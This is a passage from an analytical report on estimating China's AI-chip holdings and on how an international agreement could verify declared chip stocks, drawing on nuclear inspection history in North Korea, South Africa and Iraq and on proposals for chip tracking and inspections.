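
Falsification becomes much harder when one lie requires others. A ministry can quickly change its national total, but a grid company that lowers one factory's reading also has to alter the substation's figures. To hide 100,000 imported chips from someone counting world production, China would need Nvidia and its suppliers to falsify their books, which they have no obvious reason to do.

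Evidence that is hard to distort can still be of little use for estimating a state's compute. Nvidia's accounts are probably the most trustworthy source in the table, but they record who first bought a chip, not who has it now. A customs office can also lack good data on who has the chips in its own country, even if nobody in government wants the data to be bad. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a Malaysian minister said officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers.

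Contradictions are also useful only if someone can measure both quantities precisely enough to detect them. If China's ministry overstated its total by 300,000 H100e, the electricity needed to run those chips would be about 0.05% of national consumption, and the chips themselves would be well within the error of any supply count.

### Hiding chips and feigning them

A state may hide chips to look weak or pretend to have more than it does to look strong. Evidence that works well against one deception can work poorly against the other.

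In July 1955 the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign guests at an air show more than once. Such a display is good evidence that a bomber exists but poor evidence of how many there are. American analysts went on to project a large Soviet bomber fleet, until photographs from U-2 spy planes showed far fewer aircraft.

A state could fake a working data centre by filling a building with electric heaters. To imitate 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, it would have to draw 210 MW, or 1.8 TWh a year. At an assumed five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $92 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of real chips, which would cost well over $1 billion. If the state only had to keep up the deception for a week of thermal imaging, the electricity would cost less than $2 million. An inspector who could open a few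 randomly chosen servers would immediately discover the deception.

Hiding chips costs less but makes them less useful, because small, scattered sites are poorly suited to training a large model. The state also cannot easily remove the chips from foreign records of Nvidia's sales or Samsung's memory shipments.

An estimator should use evidence that is hard to fake, such as a teardown or a shipment that investigators traced to a Chinese buyer, to set a lower bound on the state's stock of AI compute. The upper bound should come from quantities that are hard to hide, such as world chip production or the supply of memory.

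A state may also misreport which chips it has without changing the total. If a subsidised Chinese data centre passes off smuggled Nvidia chips as Huawei's, the national total stays nearly the same, but China looks less dependent on foreign technology than it is.

### Pooling the two smuggling estimates

Averaging two estimates usually gives a more reliable result than either alone, provided that they don't share the same errors. For example, Epoch AI estimated smuggling at 530,000 H100e using diversion cases (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million) and at 700,000 H100e using the resale market (230,000 to 2.3 million).

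Both are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate of this type is as likely to be too low by a factor of two as too high by a factor of two. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations of the logarithms are

diversion: s₁ = ln(1,600,000 ÷ 180,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.66

resale: s₂ = ln(2,300,000 ÷ 230,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.70

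The more precise estimate should get more weight. If the errors are independent, the best weight for diversion is

w = s₂² ÷ (s₁² + s₂²) ≈ 0.53

The pooled estimate averages the logarithms with these weights:

530,000^0.53 × 700,000^0.47 ≈ 605,000 H100e

Its standard deviation depends on ρ, the correlation between the two errors:

s = √(w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂)

With no correlation, s is 0.48 and the 90% interval runs from about 270,000 to 1.3 million. In the table, the weights stay the same and only the correlation changes.

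| Correlation | 90% interval, H100e | High end ÷ low end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 274,000 to 1.34 million | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 245,000 to 1.49 million | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 215,000 to 1.70 million | 7.9 |
| 1 | 197,000 to 1.85 million | 9.4 |

For the diversion estimate alone the ratio in the last column is 8.9, and for the resale estimate it is 10. At a correlation of 0.7, then, the second estimate adds very little. More estimates of the same type would not help much either. The number of independent estimates that n equally good, equally correlated ones are worth is

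n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, ten are worth about 1.4, and a thousand are worth hardly any more.

Nobody has measured the correlation between Epoch AI's two estimates. It is probably fairly low, perhaps 0.3, because the largest uncertainty in the diversion estimate is the detection rate, while in the resale estimate it is vendors' sales. But good concealment would affect both, since careful smugglers are harder for prosecutors to catch and also advertise less. Both estimates would then be too low, and their agreement would be misleading. The upper end of Epoch AI's combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is 5.5 times the lower end, which seems a little too narrow if such concealment is common.

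### Estimates that share their sources

Published estimates of Chinese compute often use the same few documents and datasets.

| Shared source | Estimates that use it |
| --- | --- |
| Supermicro indictment | Epoch AI (diversion), ChinaTalk (2025 smuggling) |
| Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed | Epoch AI (diversion), C4ADS |
| Wall Street Journal's count of distributors | Grunewald and Fist, Epoch AI (resale), ChinaTalk (2024 smuggling) |
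| Financial Times's $1 billion of sales | Epoch AI (resale), ChinaTalk (2025 smuggling) |
| Epoch AI's chip sales data | Epoch AI (ownership), ChinaTalk (legal imports and Huawei) |

A single new document can therefore change several estimates at once. When news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its simulation, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The same case accounts for half of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. If the trial showed that far fewer servers had reached China, both estimates would fall.

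Legal imports and Huawei chips make up 64% of the compute that Chinese organisations own in ChinaTalk's count, and nearly all of the figures for these two categories come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's smuggling report also thanks Aqib Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's estimate, as well as Grunewald and Fist. Their comments probably improved the report, but they also made it less independent.

Chinese agencies also repeat each other, most likely because two of them announced the same count. China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for 2025 as 1,590 exaflops. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a National Data Administration report with the same figure, written as 1.59 million petaflops. In August 2025 the head of that administration had given 780,000 petaflops (780 exaflops), according to China Daily's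 *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), which is almost the same as the ministry's 788 exaflops.

Errors shared across estimates distort comparisons less than they distort totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that two companies' intervals can overlap even when one company almost certainly has more chips, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. If the estimate of Nvidia's output is 10% too high, several owners' holdings will be overstated by a similar percentage, and their ranking will barely change.

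### China's totals on one definition

The published totals for China differ less than they appear to. The last column of this table converts each total to chips owned by Chinese organisations at the end of 2025, as far as the sources allow.

| Estimate | As published | What it counts | Owned chips, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-side (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million H100e | Owned and rented chips | 1.8 million |
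| Demand-side (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million H100e | Chips needed for estimated workloads | 1.8 to 2.8 million |
| Customs-based (Epoch AI) | About 10% of world compute | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | 2.0 million |
| Ownership-based (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% of world compute | Chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers bought openly | 1.9 million |
| Official (MIIT) | 1,590 exaflops | Machines in China, of unstated types | 1.6 million |

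The adjustment removes a million rented chips from the supply-side total. The demand-side figure falls to 1.8 million if rented chips do a proportionate share of the work, and stays at 2.8 million if they do none. The customs figure is 10% of a world total of 20 million. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies own abroad and any that China bought before 2022. The ownership figure starts at just over a million, and the table adds Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chipmakers.

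All five are now consistent with a figure between 1.6 and 2.0 million, but their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it appears. The supply-side and ownership-based estimates share most of their data, and the demand-side estimate would be consistent with almost any figure. Only the official figure clearly comes from a separate count.

The official figure is 200,000 to 400,000 H100e lower than the others, perhaps because the ministry leaves out smuggled chips. If it left out all of them, its total should be near 1.37 million, ChinaTalk's sum for legal imports and domestic production, but it is about 240,000 higher. The ministry may count some smuggled chips, include gaming cards and other accelerators that ChinaTalk omits, or exaggerate. ChinaTalk's figures for domestic production could also be wrong. If Huawei made only half as many 910Cs in 2025 as in the high estimates, ChinaTalk's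 total for owned chips would fall to about 1.57 million, slightly below the ministry's.

Estimates of Huawei's output disagree, and the gap grows in 2026. In testimony to Congress published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, while Epoch AI expects 880,000. The two estimates cannot both be right unless the think tank leaves out Huawei's slower-memory chips as insufficiently advanced.

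How much of China's fleet is working is also unsettled, and the demand-side total depends heavily on Corvino's assumption of 20%.

The ministry put the total for June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops, while the National Institute of Data Development put it at 2,400. The institute's director may have attached the June date to a newer number. He gave his figure on 28 August, according to the Internet Info Agency, and at the third-quarter pace implied by the new September figure, China would have passed 2,400 exaflops in mid-August.

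Other differences come from definitions alone. For instance, ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies will have remote access to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. This matches ChinaTalk's number, but it counts only foreign cloud capacity and is for a date about two years later.

Leased data centres make it harder to separate owned chips from rented ones, because a company may install its own chips in a building it leases. Everlyn and colleagues expect overseas leasing by Chinese cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. Any chips these companies own in leased overseas data centres belong in the owned total, but neither a ministry's count of machines in China nor a customs-based count of chips in China would include them. Epoch AI's ownership data might not identify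 them as Chinese either, because a significant minority of the world's compute is in a category called "Other".

### Why bounds are safer than a single figure

A single figure doesn't show the choices behind it, and those choices can change the answer. When a distribution is skewed, for example, two honest analysts could report different averages from the same calculation. The resale estimate of smuggling has a median of 700,000 H100e but a mean of about 890,000, because a few very high values pull the mean up.

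Separate bounds make it easier to see which conclusions depend on the uncertain parts. Adding the low ends of ChinaTalk's intervals for legal, smuggled and domestic chips gives 1.15 million H100e, and adding the high ends gives 3.0 million. This range is too wide for a 90% interval if the errors are independent, but it is a better choice when a state might be hiding chips through several channels at once, because the errors would then all be in the same direction.

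Across the whole range of estimates, Chinese organisations owned more than a million H100e at the end of 2025, and probably no more than about 15% of the world total. It is still unclear whether they owned more than 2 million, so a policy that depends on that threshold has weak support. An official who wants to know whether China can already train a certain model needs the lower bound, while a negotiator worried about a secret cluster needs the upper bound.

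Clear labels on estimates also matter. The Federal Reserve's count of verified Chinese systems is a lower bound, and it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a best estimate.

Publishing a range also leaves less room for an analyst's own interests to affect the result. Nvidia said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, which contrasted the claim with a healthy black market in China. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling. Everlyn and colleagues dismiss common beliefs about Chinese data centres as "lazy assumptions" in an article that advertises their firm's paid dataset. That doesn't make their count wrong, but their firm benefits if free estimates look unreliable.

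Analysts can also have an interest in reporting uncertainty. ChinaTalk argues that its wide range of estimates should persuade the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers. This may well be good policy, but an analyst who wants more monitoring has little reason to present the existing data as adequate.

An analyst can guard against this by making assumptions that go against their own conclusion. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire argues for keeping export controls because Huawei cannot catch up. He tests the argument by assuming that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later adopted 800,000 as its own central figure. A reader who had dismissed McGuire's number because of the article's politics would have had a worse estimate. McGuire's conclusion still held at the higher number because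 it didn't depend on a low count.

Analysts can also bias a total without noticing, by checking their work only until it agrees with someone else's. ChinaTalk's two writers avoided this by keeping their results from each other until both had finished. They also published their methods, including the code for the supply-side simulations, so anyone who doubts an input can change it and rerun the calculation.

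## Checking a declared total for missing chips

Nobody has a right to test the totals that China publishes. An agreement could change that by requiring China, or any other state that signed, to declare how many chips it had, of which models and in which buildings, and to let inspectors check. The inspectors could look for one false entry, or for chips the state had left out, without having to estimate the whole stock.

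Inspectors can check the entries by visiting the listed buildings and counting the chips. Finding chips that the state left off the list is much harder, because the list doesn't show where they are. Nuclear inspectors have faced both problems for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that their early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

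### The balance used for nuclear material

Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors. Each site keeps a running account, and its operator periodically measures what is actually there. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the balance, which in words is

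material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the site produced, and shipments include recorded losses. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should end with 520 kg. If it ends with 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 8 kg matters depends on the type of plant. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the gap should be zero where the material comes in separate items, such as the fuel at most reactors. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas nearly always have a gap, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. The glossary puts the expected error (one standard deviation) at 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that separates plutonium and 25% for a waste store.

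Inspectors compare the gap with this error. If the standard deviation is 5 kg, a gap of 8 kg is 1.6 standard deviations. An honest plant would have a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one year in nine. It would have a gap of 15 kg or more only about once in 370 years.

A thief could stay within the error every year, so inspectors also add up the gaps over time. If the yearly errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 kg, the standard deviation of the 12-year total is 5 × √12 ≈ 17 kg. Someone who steals 4 kg a year will have taken 48 kg by then, or 2.8 standard deviations.

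### North Korea's 100 grams

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had done so only once, in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how inspectors tested this claim by wiping the insides of the boxes in which technicians had handled the plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium left in the waste also had a different composition from the declared plutonium, although both had supposedly come from the same rods.

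Mistakes in declarations are common, and the IAEA said that it normally clears them up by looking more closely, but it could not do so in North Korea. The evidence suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. The difference was at most a few tens of grams if the extra plutonium came from fuel used in a small research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the main reactor. Albright reports an outside estimate of 6 to 13 kg, which is 60 to 130 times the declared amount and enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

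Inspectors wanted to look for more waste at two sites near the plant. Satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had disguised both, in one case by piling earth around the lower storey of a building. North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations, according to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The finding rested on the refusal, so the board did not have to prove that any plutonium was missing.

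A year later North Korea unloaded the main reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct its operating history. An owner of undeclared chips could destroy evidence more easily, by wiping the computers' logs.

### South Africa's badly measured waste

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and accepted inspections in 1991. It declared its uranium but not the weapons. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reported an apparent discrepancy in the production plant's account for uranium-235, the form of uranium that makes a bomb explode.

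An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of waste that contains little of it. The South African managers had measured the product carefully, but not the waste, because it was worth so little. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives 370,643 kg of waste, with an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points in its uranium-235 content:

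370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

One standard deviation was 263 kg. South African officials said that two standard deviations, 526 kg, was more than five times the actual gap, from which Cochran inferred a gap of 88 to 105 kg. That is less than half a standard deviation, so it is not statistically significant. But by Cochran's figures a simple bomb needs about 55 kg of uranium-235, so the gap was large enough for one bomb and nearly enough for two.

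The inspectors could not settle the matter by measuring, so they turned to old operating records, including the plant's electricity use since 1980. These matched the declared production. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, so it could have thrown most of them away.

In 1992 the inspectors found no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. They had also visited a building that officials described as a disused facility for reactor research, but Cochran thinks it was probably the site of early weapons work. The inventory could be correct even though South Africa was hiding what the material had been for.

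President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, and by September the agency had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. But according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the statement for 2010 was the first in which the agency included South Africa among the countries where it was satisfied that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. That was 19 years after the declaration, even though South Africa had opened every site inspectors asked to see.

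### Iraq's missing anthrax

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and account for what it had made. Iraq declared 8,500 litres of anthrax. UN inspectors had calculated that it could have produced about 24,000 litres, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. The "missing" anthrax, roughly 15,500 litres, was the difference between what Iraq said it had made and what its equipment could have made, so it might never have existed.

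Chief inspector Blix (2003) also told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for 6,500 chemical bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Three weeks later, in a speech published by the National Security Archive, he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". He added that he could not rule out that they existed, and that many governments' intelligence agencies were convinced they did. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

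By then the inspectors had worked in Iraq for about four months, as UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported. They had found no significant quantities of banned weapons material, according to UNMOVIC's *SC Briefing Notes 6 June 2003* (2003), Blix's report for the inspection body he led. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had not kept records good enough to prove it.

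A gap is strong evidence of hiding only if honest states rarely have one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that any state hiding them would have a gap. If 5% of honest states also have one, finding a gap raises the probability to 83%. If 80% of honest states have one because war and secrecy have ruined their records, it rises only to 24%.

The opposite error had occurred earlier in Iraq. Baker notes that before 1991 the country came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites.

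### Writing the balance for chips

For a state's chips, the equivalent is

unaccounted remainder = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips − closing count

The figures available for China give an idea of how well this would work today. The industry ministry's total rose by about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Half of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's production that year is 440,000. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 240,000, and other Chinese chipmakers perhaps 100,000. Hardly any legal H200s had arrived. If nobody exported or scrapped any chips,

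440,000 + 240,000 + 100,000 − 600,000 = 180,000 H100e

would be missing from the ministry's count. But Grunewald's lower forecast implies only about 100,000 from Huawei. The remainder would then be −160,000, meaning that the ministry had counted chips that nobody seems to have supplied. With errors this large, the balance cannot show whether China's count is too low or too high.

Koopmanschap and Barten look at the whole world, using Epoch AI's data:

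| Owner | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Known company | 15.7 million |
| In China, company not identified | 1.12 million |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the figures are almost certainly in H100e, since Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. The last two categories make up the 4.5 million that they could not trace to a company. Much of this can be explained. China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's share for chips that Chinese customers bought openly. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million untraced.

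If the other 19 million H100e are where their owners say, the world's secret clusters contain at most that missing million in total, because a state cannot hide chips that nobody made. But the missing chips could be spread over university laboratories, small cloud companies and warehouses, with no secret cluster at all. Treating them as a hidden stock would repeat the mistake made over Iraq.

The limit is also uncertain. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Megaspeed was a known owner when 50,000 of its chips could not be found, so a hidden cluster could include some of the 15.7 million. The world total is also an estimate, and a 5% error in it would be as large as the remainder.

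Even if the limit holds, it allows a lot of compute. A million H100e could handle more than 150 training runs the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at once. In one place, they would need roughly 1 to 2 GW of power and satellite imagery would almost certainly reveal the site, so a state would have to spread them out to hide them.

### Why chips are easier to count than uranium, and easier to move

Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so an honest account should balance exactly. If a chip is missing, inspectors know which one and can ask its last recorded owner what happened to it, which was not possible with South Africa's uranium.

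The exception is the factory, where some chips fail. Suppose a company starts packaging a million chips and reports that 70% work when 80% do. It then has 100,000 working chips recorded as scrap. Inspectors would have to count the scrap and watch the company destroy it.

The small number of suppliers also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for them, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's own factories are a partial exception. The state that inspectors would be checking controls the factories' records, so inspectors would need to be inside the factories.

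AI chips are easier to move undetected than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, whereas a server with eight AI chips emits nothing distinctive and fits in a van. Chips also contain nothing like the americium that revealed when North Korea had separated its plutonium.

Missing chips become less of a concern for inspectors over time. Uranium that South Africa enriched in 1978 would still work in a bomb, but Epoch AI expects AI chips to last only three to six years. World production is also growing so fast that old chips soon make up a much smaller share of the total. A million missing H100e was 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but would be little more than 2% after adding the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

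The opening stock would be the least reliable figure in the account, because Nvidia and its dealers sold millions of chips before anyone tracked them. Some dealers will have lost their records or gone out of business. An agreement signed now would therefore be weakest in its first few years, while the untracked chips were still useful.

### What 300 random visits can show

Inspectors can also visit places where chips might be. If a share p of the candidate sites hide chips, the chance that n random visits find at least one of them is

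1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1%, a 95% chance takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298 visits, or about 300.

| Share of sites hiding chips | Visits for a 95% chance | Visits for a 99% chance | Visits for a 95% chance if half the visits to a hiding place fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,990 |

The total number of sites hardly matters if it is much larger than the number of visits, so 300 visits are about as informative in a country with 10,000 candidate sites as in one with a million. But if a state has a single secret site among 1,000 candidates, inspectors who visit 300 have only a 30% chance of finding it, and they would need to visit 950 for a 95% chance.

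Inspections that find nothing also don't rule out a large hidden stock of chips. If inspectors visit 300 of a country's 10,000 candidate sites and find nothing, there could still be about 100 hidden sites. If each held 10,000 H100e, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, together they would hold all of the missing one million H100e.

Visits to the right place can fail too. Inspectors visited the half-buried building in North Korea in September 1992, before they saw the satellite photographs. They saw a one-storey military building and had no equipment for finding a basement. Random visits also cannot find a hiding place that is not on the list of candidates, so the nuclear agency relies on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

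Sampling works better inside a declared site. If an operator declares 50,000 chips but has moved 500 of them elsewhere, checking about 300 serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves and should read them electronically, since an operator could swap the stickers.

### Proposals to track chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They argue that these centres may be hard to find and that developers may soon be able to train one model across many small sites, whereas all the chips come from a narrow supply chain.

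Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none left. Later, servers around the world could check each chip's location by sending it coded messages and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and move the chip anywhere without failing the check.

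*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what chips do and treats the search for hidden ones as a separate task. It proposes six layers of checks: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each should be able to expose a violation on its own. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But their failures might not be independent, because a state that employs only a few loyal people at a secret site weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

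The last three layers could start soonest because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. To find existing chips, it would combine factory tracking with compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity records and inspections at short notice.

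The difference in scale matters more than the difference in methods. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so they can ignore a few missing servers. Under the draft agreement, three missing eight-chip servers could be a violation. A remainder of a million H100e would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 H100e each.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these three, and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

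### Cost, secrecy and states outside the agreement

The cost of inspections depends mostly on the size of the smallest site that inspectors have to check. Baker roughly calculated that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and a cluster of 16 H100s draws less than 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean giving up useful advances in AI.

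Secrecy may be a harder objection. An inspector with access to an AI company's computers might steal a model worth billions of dollars, or plant something in the system. Baker answers that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. This is a good precedent for disclosing where computers are, but a weaker one for letting a rival connect devices to them. Counting chips requires much less access than checking what they compute, so states might agree to that first.

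Baker and colleagues also warn that the checks could concentrate information and power. If the same mechanism can switch chips off, whoever controls it could use it against a political opponent or a commercial rival. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

The account would miss compute if a member exported chips to a state that had refused to join, recorded the export correctly and then used the chips over the internet. The draft agreement would therefore restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could get nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI or, if that failed, by imposing sanctions.

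A member could also leave. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was withdrawing from the nuclear treaty, which required only three months' notice. A state that left a chip agreement would keep its chips, but most of them would wear out within about six years, and the state would lose that compute unless it could make its own replacements.
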